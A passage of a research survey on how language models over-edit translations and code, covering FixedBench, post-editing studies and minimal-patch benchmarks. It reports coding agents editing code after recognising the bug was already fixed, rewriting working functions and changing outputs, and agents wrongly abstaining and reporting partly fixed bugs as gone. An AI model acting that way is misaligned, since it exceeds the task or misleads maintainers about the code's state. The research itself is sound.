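| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.4 | 0 |

*LangMark* concludes that GPT-4o was the only model able to improve on the draft. This slightly understates the results of three other models, which beat the draft in four languages, but their gains were mostly small, and none of the eight models improved the Portuguese drafts.

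The larger models from Google and Anthropic did worse than the same companies' smaller models because they edited more often. *LangMark* measured precision and recall for the decision to edit, regardless of whether the edit was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher recall than GPT-4o, meaning it changed more of the passages that the linguists had changed, but it also changed many that they had left alone. All the models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling which passages need editing.

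Scoring with chrF also favours the draft. A linguist who corrects a draft keeps most of its words, so the final version is closer to the draft than to an equally good translation in different words. chrF is therefore a poor test of translation quality, though it can reasonably test whether a model can make the linguist's changes and no others.

### Models that change almost every segment

Human post-editors leave many passages unchanged even when their job is to improve them. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (May 2026), Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot compared human post-editors with six open language models. Professionals had translated 960 English passages into 54 languages, and other professionals had revised those translations. The models revised the same first translations, with the whole document as context.

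The models changed between 87% and 99% of the passages. The human revisers changed about half, though the paper reports 42.8% in one place and 52.2% in another. Gemma 4 models left 6% to 8% of the passages unchanged, and Qwen3 models left 1% to 3%. Professional translators wrote the drafts. The instructions also mentioned improving quality, which invites changes, so the models might have been more restrained with a different prompt or with worse drafts.

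Most of the changes did not help, at least as measured by MetricX-24, an automatic error score in which lower is better. The human drafts scored 3.02. Marmonier and colleagues tested ten set-ups, running most of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Only the two set-ups using the largest Gemma model improved on the drafts, scoring 2.90 and 2.76. The other eight scored between 3.05 and 5.73. MetricX compared each version with the revised human translation, which gives the draft some of the same advantage it had in *LangMark*.

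Humans and models also differed in what they changed. Marmonier and colleagues measured how literal each translation was, using signs such as how closely its words and grammar matched the English. A literal French version of "I have other fish to fry" would mention fish and frying, while a free one would use a French idiom. Human revisers were slightly more likely to change literal passages, while every model was more likely to change freer ones, where the translator has often departed from the English on purpose.

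These tendencies are weak. The correlation between literalness and the chance of a change was +0.03 for the humans and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models, on a scale from −1 to 1. Literalness explains only about 1% of the variation in which passages the models changed. When they changed a passage, most of the models usually made it even less literal, so they were not simply bringing idiomatic translations closer to the English.

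### Sinhala: copying, over-editing and few successes

The September 2026 study by Wijesiri and colleagues trained small models to post-edit translations from English into Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka. The hardest material was literary text that Google Translate had translated and professionals had corrected. On a sample of 200 sentences that needed editing according to those professionals, the models failed in different ways:

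| | Gemma 3 1B | NLLB-600M |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the draft | 71.5% | 48.0% |
| Changed the draft | 28.5% | 52.0% |
| Matched the human correction | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Gemma, a general language model, mostly copied the draft. About 14% of the edits it did make matched the human version, and seven of those eight matching edits were changes to punctuation. NLLB, a translation model from Meta, edited nearly twice as often, but only about 5% of its edits matched. On the full literary test set, both models' output was further from the human version than the draft was, by 0.9 points of TER for Gemma and 5.8 for NLLB.

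Gemma often copied drafts that needed correction. In 59 of the 200 sentences, the human had corrected an error of meaning, such as "sobbed" translated as "screamed". Gemma copied the draft in 48 of these sentences and did not match the human's correction in any of the 59.

Wijesiri and colleagues then tested whether holding the model back would help. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time and choose each from a list of probabilities. The researchers multiplied the probability of any token that did not appear nearby in the draft by e^−λ. With λ = 2, such a token keeps only 13.5% of its probability, so it must be more than seven times as likely as the best token from the draft to replace it. This resembles GECToR's bias towards keeping words, but it works on a model that writes freely. The table gives TER against the human correction, where lower is better, for Gemma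 on the literary drafts and on a set of much poorer drafts:

| λ | Literary drafts | Poor drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.8 | 57.2 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 56.1 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 55.5 |
| Draft unchanged | 25.0 | 59.2 |

On the literary text, the penalty helped only by stopping the model from editing, and the best result only matched the draft's. On the poor drafts, a moderate penalty removed more bad edits than good ones and beat both the draft and the model without a penalty. At λ = 5, most of that gain disappeared because the model copied errors from the drafts. Developers can run the same test on any post-editor whose token probabilities they can access. If no value of λ beats the draft, the sensible choice is to leave the drafts alone.

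Using Gemma's confidence to decide when to edit would not have fixed the literary results. Its tokens had an average probability of 0.81 in correct edits and 0.80 in unnecessary ones. It was as confident when it copied a word that needed changing as when it copied a correct one. Reducing the penalty when the model was confident worked worse than keeping it fixed.

A much stronger model was no better as a gate. Wijesiri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to say whether each of 200 literary drafts contained a genuine error, and to edit only those that did. It edited 192 of them, including 48 of the 54 that the human post-editors had left unchanged. Editing every draft would have been right 73% of the time, and GPT-5.2's decisions to edit were right 75% of the time. The edited texts were much further from the human versions than the drafts were, with a TER of 36.8 against 28.8. When Wijesiri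 and colleagues skipped the gate and told GPT-5.2 to make as few changes as possible and leave style alone, the TER was 37.5.

### Human post-editors also make optional changes

In all of these comparisons, a human edit counts as evidence that the draft needed one, but post-editors also make preferential changes, replacing acceptable wording with wording they like better. The instructions for the Sinhala material allowed such changes but did not require them. Some changes replaced a borrowed English word with a native one, and others a literary verb form with a spoken one.

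Wijesiri and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 200 human edits from each type of text. It classed 49.5% of the edits to literature as stylistic changes or complete rewrites of adequate sentences, compared with 48.0% for Wikipedia articles and 24.5% for news. Three native speakers checked 100 of the literary labels, and their agreement with one another was 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemma copied the draft in 143 of the 200 literary sentences. If the labels are roughly right, nearly half of the human edits it missed there were unnecessary, and about half repaired actual errors of meaning or grammar.

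Preferential changes also make poor training examples when post-editors apply them inconsistently. Wijesiri and colleagues suspect this is why Gemma learned so little from the literary text. The amount of stylistic editing cannot be the whole explanation, because the Wikipedia text had almost the same share of stylistic edits, yet Gemma's edits there brought it slightly closer to the human version. Retraining without the stylistic examples did not help. The remaining corrections may also have been inconsistent, but the study did not prove this.

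A model can also make many optional changes and still produce a translation that professionals like. In *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), three professional translators ranked five Korean versions of each of 886 passages from best (1) to worst (5). GPT-4o-mini's edits of single passages had an average rank of 2.39, about level with the human post-editors' 2.58, while the unedited drafts came last at 4.49. Kim and Kim concluded that most of the models' edits were paraphrases. The translators ranked the finished texts and were not asked whether each change was necessary.

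The standard for translation is shifting from human references towards texts that machines have written or edited. *REBEAL* (2026) says in its full title that human references are "no longer the best translation". WMT's references for 2026 came from edited machine translations or from synthetic ones. Cohere had a stronger language model edit an earlier system's drafts, then used the results to train *North Small Translate* (2026) to translate and post-edit. If the stronger model rewords good drafts, the new one may learn to do the same.

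Wijesiri and colleagues recommend that human post-editors record, when they first edit the drafts, which corrections were necessary and which were a matter of taste. Developers could then train a post-editing model on only the necessary corrections, and count it as restraint when the model leaves the rest of the draft unchanged.

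## Bug reports that were already fixed

A developer may ask for a bug fix without knowing that someone has already made it. The assistant should then leave the code unchanged and explain why, just as a post-editor should leave a good translation as it is. Coding agents, which are language models that can read a project's files, run commands and edit the code, often make changes anyway. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) calls this action bias, a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right, and introduces a benchmark called FixedBench to measure it.

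Reports that need no new code are common, but it's unclear how many are out of date. Gloaguen and colleagues cite a 2013 study that found duplicates could make up as much as 49% of bug reports. *Automated Root-Cause Subclassification and No-Code Fix Generation for Invalid Bug Reports* (2026) counted 2,285 duplicates in the Brave web browser's repository, plus 4,463 reports that were invalid for other reasons. A duplicate isn't always out of date, since the original bug may still be open.

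### Turning solved bugs into tasks that need no change

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each report comes with the unrepaired code, the developers' fix, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Agents normally start from the unrepaired code. Gloaguen and colleagues picked 200 tasks at random, applied the developers' fix first, and then gave the agent the original bug report. The tests already passed, so the code needed no changes.

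In FixedBench, an agent abstains if it leaves the executable code unchanged. It may still edit comments, documentation and tests, because a careful maintainer might add a test in case the bug comes back. Changing any other line counts as a failure, even if the program behaves exactly as before. FixedBench therefore counts unnecessary edits but doesn't measure how many of them broke something. It also doesn't cover fixes that are needed but too large, since none of its 200 tasks needs a fix.

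Gloaguen and colleagues tested the agents in two settings. In the best case, the agent can run the project's tests immediately and read its Git history, a record of changes to the code in which the most recent entry is the fix. In the worst case, the history is missing and the agent has to install the software the project depends on before it can run any tests.

Even in the best case, the five tested models changed working code in 35% to 65% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 35% and GPT-5.4 mini in 39.5%. In the worst case, their rates rose to 50% and 47.5%. In another version of the best case, the project already contained a test for the reported bug, so running it would have shown the bug was gone. Sonnet still edited the code in 27% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 30%.

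### Four sets of instructions

These results come from giving the agent only the bug report. Gloaguen and colleagues also tried three longer prompts. The first asked the agent to edit the codebase to address the report. The second told it to reproduce the bug (make it happen again) and then fix it. The third also told it to reproduce the bug first, but added, "If the issue is not present (anymore), report that and don't make changes." The table gives the percentage of already-fixed tasks in which the agent correctly abstained, and of real bugs it solved in the ordinary version of SWE-bench Verified.

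| Instructions | Sonnet 4.6 abstained | GPT-5.4 mini abstained | Sonnet 4.6 solved real bugs | GPT-5.4 mini solved real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 | 72.0 | 60.8 |
| Edit the code | 56.5 | 36.5 | 70.0 | 69.0 |
| Reproduce, then fix | 65.5 | 47.5 | 71.5 | 67.5 |
| Reproduce, then fix or abstain | 80.5 | 88.5 | 72.5 | 65.5 |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. Adding the option to abstain helped both models considerably, and neither solved fewer ordinary bugs than it did with the report alone. In the worst case, the option raised correct abstention to 73% for Sonnet and 85% for GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.3 Codex, running in the open-source agent program Sorcar, improved from 58% to 84%.

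Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents need to be told that abstaining counts as success. Their experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of telling them, because the two reproduction prompts also differ in another way. The first includes the instruction "Then fix the issue" whatever the agent finds, so an agent that follows it literally has to edit something. The second replaces this with an instruction to make no changes if the bug is gone. A prompt to reproduce the bug, with only a note that making no changes is acceptable, would separate the effect of permission from the effect of a direct instruction.

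Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made little difference. When it was given only the bug report, its correct abstention rate was 61.5% at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra high. The main experiment also used extra-high effort and gave 60.5%, so two results at the same setting differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point difference between the lowest and highest settings. There may be a small benefit, but 200 tasks are too few to detect it.

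### Agents that edited after finding the bug gone

To find out what led to the edits, Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 of Sonnet's runs and defined ten kinds of behaviour. GPT-5.4 then labelled the remaining runs from the commands the agent ran and their output. When the researchers compared its labels with their own, they had also marked about 80% of the behaviours it reported, and it had found 75% of those they had marked. The percentages below are therefore approximate.

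| Sonnet 4.6 on already-fixed bugs | Bug report only | Reproduce, then fix | Reproduce, then fix or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the bug before editing | 42.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Recognised that the bug was gone | 68.0% | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Abstained | 65.0% | 65.5% | 80.5% |

When instructed to reproduce the bug, Sonnet checked for it in more runs and more often recognised that it was gone. But the abstention rate stayed the same, so in at least 14% of runs Sonnet recognised that there was nothing to fix and edited the code anyway. With the option to abstain, Sonnet recognised fixed bugs at almost the same rate but left the code alone much more often.

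When Sonnet had only the bug report, the bigger problem was that it failed to notice the fix. It edited the code in 70 of the 200 tasks, and in about 52 of those it never recognised that the bug was gone. Sonnet abstained in about 79% of the runs in which it checked the Git history and in about half of the others. This doesn't prove that checking the history caused it to abstain. Sonnet also abstained more often in runs where it reproduced the bug first, yet telling it to do so didn't raise the abstention rate.

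In 87% of the runs with an unnecessary edit, Sonnet changed something other than the reported bug. In 47% of them, it made an edit that did not affect the program's behavior, although GPT-5.4 applied that label more readily than the human readers did. Sonnet added a test in 69% of the runs where it correctly abstained, compared with 41% of the runs with an unnecessary edit. Adding a test may give an agent something useful to do without changing working code.

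A post by ETH SRI, the Zurich laboratory behind FixedBench, describes individual runs from an earlier version of the experiment. In one, GPT-5.4 mini received a report about the part of the web framework Django that opens a PostgreSQL command line. It edited the code immediately, ran the relevant test only afterward, and submitted the unnecessary change. When its instructions included a short remark about abstaining, it reproduced the issue first and left the code alone. In another run, GLM-5 found the commit that had fixed the reported bug, but then edited an unrelated part of the code to fix a bug that didn't exist.

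### The cost on partly fixed bugs

Sometimes an earlier patch failed to fix the bug. To test this case, Gloaguen and colleagues had a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, attempt the SWE-bench bugs and kept about 150 cases in which its patch failed the tests. They applied each failed patch and gave the agent the original bug report. Abstaining was wrong in these cases because the code still needed to be changed.

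| | Sonnet 4.6, report only | Sonnet 4.6, fix or abstain | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, fix or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed bug: abstained (right) | 65.0% | 80.5% | 60.5% | 88.5% |
| Partly fixed bug: abstained (wrong) | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
| Partly fixed bug: repaired | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

The prompt that reduced unnecessary edits also increased over-abstention, much as raising a confidence threshold would block both good and bad edits. Both models abstained at least as often on partly fixed bugs as on fully fixed ones, whichever prompt they had. The two sets of tasks differ, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but they provide no evidence that the agents could tell a working repair from a failed one.

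The failed patch lowered solve rates more than the prompt did. Sonnet solved 27% of the bugs and GPT-5.4 mini 24% when they started from the unpatched code. When they started from the failed patch and had only the report, they solved 9% and 5% of the same bugs. An agent that looks for signs of a repair can find them in a failed patch too, and the patched code may no longer fail exactly as the report describes.

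Judged only by edits and repairs, the longer prompt still looks worthwhile. For every 100 fully fixed bugs, it prevents about 16 unnecessary edits by Sonnet and 28 by GPT-5.4 mini. For every 100 partly fixed bugs, the agents make two or three fewer repairs, a difference small enough to be chance. But when an agent wrongly abstains, it also follows the prompt's instruction to report that the bug is gone, and a maintainer who believes the report may close the issue while users still have the problem. Keeping the issue open until the person who reported it confirms the fix would limit that harm. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach tried at Google, which screens bugs and patches before developers see them.

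The main FixedBench test can't detect over-abstention, because an agent that never edits anything would score 100%. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail that makes acting right in one and wrong in the other, and the agent has to get both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect no more than 25%. The tasks cover office and personal errands as well as code. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and models' skill at completing tasks was only weakly related to their skill at declining them.

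Scoring bugs in pairs would change the verdict on the FixedBench prompt. Each pair would contain a partly fixed bug and its fully fixed version, and the agent would pass only if it edited the first and left the second alone. Its score could not exceed the share of partly fixed bugs it edited at all. For Sonnet, that limit would fall from 29% with only the bug report to 19% with the longer prompt, and for GPT-5.4 mini it would fall from 23% to 6%.

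### Whether training explains action bias

Gloaguen and colleagues attribute action bias to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They argue that nearly all the coding tasks used in this training require a change. A model rewarded only for patches has had no chance to learn that an empty patch can be right.

Published training methods support the first part of this argument. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, accepts a task only if its tests fail on the original code. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) submits an empty patch to each candidate task and flags any task that rewards it. Both checks are sensible because a task that accidentally rewards an empty patch would teach the model to do nothing. But they also remove every task in which the right answer is to leave the code unchanged.

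Training can also remove the evidence that a bug was already fixed. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that agents read the Git history as a shortcut in 5% to 20% of cases, because it could contain the answer. Its developers now reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works. This prevents cheating, but an agent trained that way gets no practice at checking whether someone has already fixed the bug.

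Weak tests could contribute to the opposite fault, leaving code unchanged when it still needs a fix. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) examined 300 patches that had passed their tests during training and found that at least 29% were wrong. A model rewarded for incomplete repairs has less incentive to learn to recognise them. This might help explain the results on partly fixed bugs, but nobody has tested the link.

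Doug Seven (2026), in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*, puts more of the blame on the request. Seven, who builds AI coding tools, argues that "fix this bug" implies that there is a bug, and that a junior engineer given the same order might also change something to avoid coming back with nothing. Seven's main evidence is the earlier ETH SRI experiment, in which the option to abstain raised GPT-5.4 mini's success from 24% to 77%. That run used different tasks, more than half of them from less well-known projects, which may be why its starting figure is lower than FixedBench's 60.5%. Seven concludes that the model already had the ability and that the new wording allowed it to use it.

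That is a fair reading of the results on fully fixed bugs, where Sonnet often recognised the repair and edited anyway. It fits the partly fixed bugs poorly, because the same wording made the models abstain there when they should have acted. The two explanations are compatible, since training may have given the models a habit of editing that a clear instruction can override. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that outdated instruction files can also cause needless edits.

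Research on unnecessary tool calls, a related habit, suggests that a model's tendency to act can be separate from its ability. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied six models that often called a tool, such as a search engine, when they didn't need one. The models' internal activity showed that each leaned towards calling a tool even when its signals for and against were equally strong. Cancelling this bias reduced the needless calls and hardly affected the necessary ones. The study doesn't show where the bias came from, but *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) points to training as a possible source. It describes a small model that, after reinforcement learning, relied on tools even for trivial questions. In somewhat larger models, a different training objective reduced tool use by about 20% and improved performance by about 10%.

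To test directly whether training is the main cause of unnecessary edits by coding agents, a developer could train copies of one model on the same bugs but vary the share of tasks that need no change. These tasks are easy to produce, because the FixedBench method works on any collection that includes the correct repairs. The developer would apply the repair, give the model the original report and reward an empty patch. If training is the main cause, the copies that saw more of these tasks should make fewer unnecessary edits when given only the bug report. The developer could also test a model before and after its usual reinforcement learning. If the model edited fixed code just as often before that stage, the stage could not be the main cause.

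The training tasks would also have to include failed repairs, or the model might learn to make no change whenever it saw a recent commit about the bug. Staruch and colleagues' grammar corrector lost little recall when they trained it on some correct sentences, but much more when they trained it on a larger share of them. A coding agent could similarly become too passive.

### Results on newer models

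FixedBench's published results stop at the models of early 2026, but *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) has since tested newer ones on a similar decision. Agents received a code change or a user's complaint and had to either update the software's documentation or leave it unchanged. Of the 117 tasks in the main test, 82 needed an update and 35 didn't.

| Agent | Unnecessary updates (of 35) | Needed updates missed (of 82) |
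|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 14 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 8 | 16 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 17 |

Agents that made fewer unnecessary updates generally missed more of the needed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 each made 22 wrong decisions, but most of GPT-5.6 Sol's were unnecessary updates and most of Opus 4.8's were omissions. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on GPT-5.5, making seven fewer unnecessary updates and only one more omission. Every agent was explicitly given the option to abstain, but GPT-5.5 still edited most of the pages that needed no change. These results may not carry over to bug reports, because deciding whether readers need to know about a code change is a different judgement from deciding whether a bug is gone.

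Later coding benchmarks find similar lapses. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured unnecessary precautions, such as backing up data that the project can regenerate. Its tasks also come in pairs, and one version states a fact that makes the precaution pointless. Across eight models, agents took an unnecessary precaution in 11% to 59% of runs despite having that fact available. Models that completed more tasks did not reliably take fewer unnecessary precautions, so better coding ability alone may not fix action bias.

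The clearest example among the newest models comes from *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark written by senior software engineers. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split donations between organisations. The app could already do this, and Claude Opus 5.5 had come across the relevant code, but it still built a second system with its own interface and database structure. All 267 of its tests passed. The right response was to point out the existing feature and ask what the user needed. Ten of the benchmark's 60 tasks have a false premise, but the public results give only one overall pass rate per model, so they don't show how often the newest models make this mistake.

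## One-line bugs and rewritten functions

The bugs in FixedBench are already fixed, but a real bug requires some change to the code, so over-editing depends on how much else the assistant changes. Ordinary bug reports are a poor basis for measuring this because a developer's own patch may be larger than necessary. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) avoided this problem in *When Models Edit Too Much* by planting the bugs themselves.

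Zhu and colleagues started with 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with reference solutions and tests. A program made one or two small changes to each function, such as replacing < with <=, shifting a list index by one or turning a plus into a minus. They kept only the altered functions that failed their tests. The minimal edit is to undo the changes. In half of the functions this means changing a single token (here a word, number or symbol), and it never affects more than two lines.

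In one task, the planted bug is an off-by-one error, and correcting that line makes all five of the function's tests pass. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Its version also passed all five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose repairs all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the size of the rewrite depended mostly on the model.

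### Measuring the excess

The main measure compares three versions of a function: the code with the planted bug (C), the correct original (G) and the model's repair (M). The distance d between two versions is the number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. The excess edit distance is

d(M, C) − d(G, C).

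A score of zero means the model's patch was as small as the minimal edit.

Suppose a function should count the scores of at least 50, and the planted bug has changed >= to >. Its body is now

```
return sum(s > 50 for s in scores)
```

This has 11 tokens, and the minimal edit replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 1/11, or 0.09. A model restores the >= but also adds a check above it:

```
if not scores:
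    return 0
```

The check adds six tokens and is useless, because the sum over an empty list is already 0. The repaired body has 17 tokens and is seven edits away from the buggy one, so d(M, C) is 7/17, or 0.41, and the excess is 0.32. In a function of 110 tokens, the average for these tasks, the same check would produce an excess of only about 0.05, so the same score can represent very different amounts of code.

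The second measure is added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, published by the software company SonarSource. Each branch or loop adds roughly 1, plus another 1 for every level of nesting around it. The useless check above adds 1, and it would add 2 inside a loop. The added complexity is the repair's score minus the score of the correct original. It can reveal when a short patch makes the logic harder to read.

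Three developers with five to ten years' experience compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Where most of them had a preference, they found the patch with the smaller excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The second result almost follows from the definition of excess distance, which itself measures a kind of faithfulness, but the first is good evidence that the score tracks how hard a patch is to review. Added complexity matched their preferences less often, in 73% of cases for ease of review and 69% for faithfulness.

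A large excess can also come from a valid repair that looks different from the reference. To check for this, one annotator examined 100 working repairs with high excess distances, found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and could not decide about 4. Of the 96 decided cases, 82.3% were over-edited. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tests necessity more directly by removing parts of repository-level patches and rerunning the tests.

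### How much the models rewrote

The table gives results for five models without extended reasoning, first with a plain request to fix the function and then with an added instruction to keep the original code. The excess and complexity figures cover only repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Instruction to keep the code | Functions fixed | Excess distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
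| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
| | Yes | 93.2% | 0.056 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| | Yes | 88.0% | 0.082 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| | Yes | 83.5% | 0.157 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | No | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 |
| | Yes | 77.0% | 0.210 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 |
| | Yes | 78.2% | 0.285 | 1.72 |

With the plain request, GPT-5.5 had more than four times the excess of Opus 4.7 and fixed fewer functions. Evidently, keeping a patch small doesn't have to make it less correct.

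The plain request may have encouraged some of the extra code. It ended with "Fix and complete my function", although the function only needed a line or two corrected. A model that took "complete" seriously had some reason to add input checks. But Opus received the same request and mostly left the rest of the function alone.

To see what the rewriting consisted of, Zhu and colleagues produced 2,000 buggy versions of the functions and had five leading models repair them all. Of the 8,195 repairs that passed, 32% had no excess, about a quarter had an excess above 0.3, and 530 (6%) had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of those 530. It also sorted all 530 into types, without being told which model had written each one:

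| Type of over-editing | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra checks and fallbacks | 64% | GPT-5.5 corrected a check on numeric data, then added JSON parsing and new error handling |
| Solving the task again in a different way | 63% | DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 35% | GPT-5.5 wrote processor readings as one JSON array instead of one record per line |
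| Added features | 24% | DeepSeek V3.2 gave a plot extra curves, a legend and a grid |
| Backup resources | 3% | GPT-5.5 added a fixed list of common words in case the usual list was unavailable |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a repair can belong to several types. Changes to outputs are the most likely to do damage. For example, another program that reads the processor log line by line would stop working, even though the function passes all its tests. The 35% is approximate because five models that labelled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this type.

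Difficult bugs weren't the main trigger. Of the bug types Zhu and colleagues highlight, errors in slice bounds, which decide where a section of a list begins and ends, had both the highest pass rate (87%) and the largest excess (0.35). The researchers suggest that models treat a wrong index as a sign of a missing safety check, so they add the check as well as correcting the index. However, the main set of 400 functions contains only three slice bugs, and the larger set reuses the same functions, so the excess figure may depend on a few of them. Wrong list indexes, which were more common, also had a high excess (0.24).

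### Asking the model to keep the original code

The preservation instruction adds the clause "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request. Zhu and colleagues tried it in 50 settings, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. The average excess distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, added complexity fell by 26.6%, and the pass rate rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. Edits were smaller in every setting, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them.

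The higher pass rate means roughly one in eight failures disappeared. This is better than the results from grammar correction would suggest, since Qwen3-8B missed many more errors when Karpo and Chernodub told it to make minimal edits. One likely reason is that the coding instruction protects the surrounding code without raising doubt that there is a bug to fix. A model that rewrites less also has fewer chances to break something. But every function in the test had a bug, so the result doesn't show whether the clause would help a model leave working code alone.

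Asking for a small patch more explicitly worked better still on Qwen3-14B, the one model on which Zhu and colleagues compared several wordings:

| Instruction | Functions fixed | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Find the bug first, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
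| Change no more than three lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

One percentage point is only four functions, so the pass rates are too close to rank. The differences in excess are much larger. Asking for the smallest possible patch is a sensible default, whereas a fixed limit of three lines would rule out the right repair for any bug that needs four.

Extended reasoning had mixed effects. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's excess slightly, from 0.101 to 0.094, and halved its added complexity. GPT-5.5's excess hardly changed, but its added complexity rose from 0.79 to 1.02. With GPT-5.4, reasoning increased the excess from 0.33 to 0.39 under the plain request, but reduced it from 0.29 to 0.23 when the model was also told to keep the original code. More reasoning may lead a model to further improvements as well as to the bug, and the instruction to keep the original code may affect which of these happens.

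Larger models did not reliably make smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5-Coder ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger ones generally fixed more functions, but excess editing rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion version to 0.127 in the 32-billion version.

An instruction that works on a ten-line function may do little in a large project. *Refine After Generation* (2026) examined 28 approaches to fixing real bugs in whole repositories. Those that explicitly asked for minimal patches averaged 209% more changes than the developers made, compared with 191% more for those that didn't. The approaches differed in many other ways, so this was not a controlled test of the instruction.

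### Precision and recall for bug fixes

Excess distance gives one score to a whole patch, even when the function had several bugs. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai and colleagues (2026) score each bug separately. They had language models plant one to four single-line bugs in each program and recorded every correct fix. The finished set has 5,751 buggy programs.

To score a repair, a program takes the model's edit for one bug, applies the reference fixes for all the others, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model has fixed that bug. Bug-level recall is the share of bugs fixed. Edit-level precision is the share of changed lines that were necessary for the fixes. For each fixed bug, the program looks for the smallest part of the model's edit that still passes the tests, and gives credit for up to two lines more than the reference fix.

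Suppose a program has two one-line bugs and a model changes ten lines. One line fixes the first bug, three fix the second in a roundabout way, and the other six are unnecessary. The model's recall is 100% because it fixed both bugs, and its precision is 40% because four of the ten changed lines helped fix them.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs passing all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
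| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4% | 83.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7% | 71.7% | 76.1% |

The last two models passed the tests on more than 76% of programs, but their precision was 45% or less. Anyone choosing a model by test results alone would have picked DeepSeek, which had the highest pass rate in the table but was one of the heaviest rewriters. Both models' recall is lower than their pass rate because a completely rewritten function can work without containing an edit that matches any planted bug. Chai and colleagues deliberately made the set harder by removing 1,838 programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly. With those included, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision is 50%.

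The models rewrote this much even when told to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits and leave correct lines unchanged. When Chai and colleagues removed those restrictions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's stayed below 20%. Letting models try again after a failure raised their pass rates but generally not their precision. Anthropic's Claude Code, which could also see the tests and error messages, reached only about 50% precision.

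Some of the unnecessary edits broke the programs. Chai and colleagues inspected repairs that failed their tests despite containing some correct edits. In 39% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but introduced a new error elsewhere, so a patch containing only the fixes would have passed.

In a pilot, Chai and colleagues found that simple bugs made by swapping operators were too easy, with leading models reaching at least 90% on both precision and pass rate. This seems to conflict with the large rewrites that Zhu and colleagues observed on similar bugs. The strict instructions probably explain part of the difference, as does the scoring, because a patch that changes three lines to fix a one-line bug can still earn full precision if the repair needs all three.

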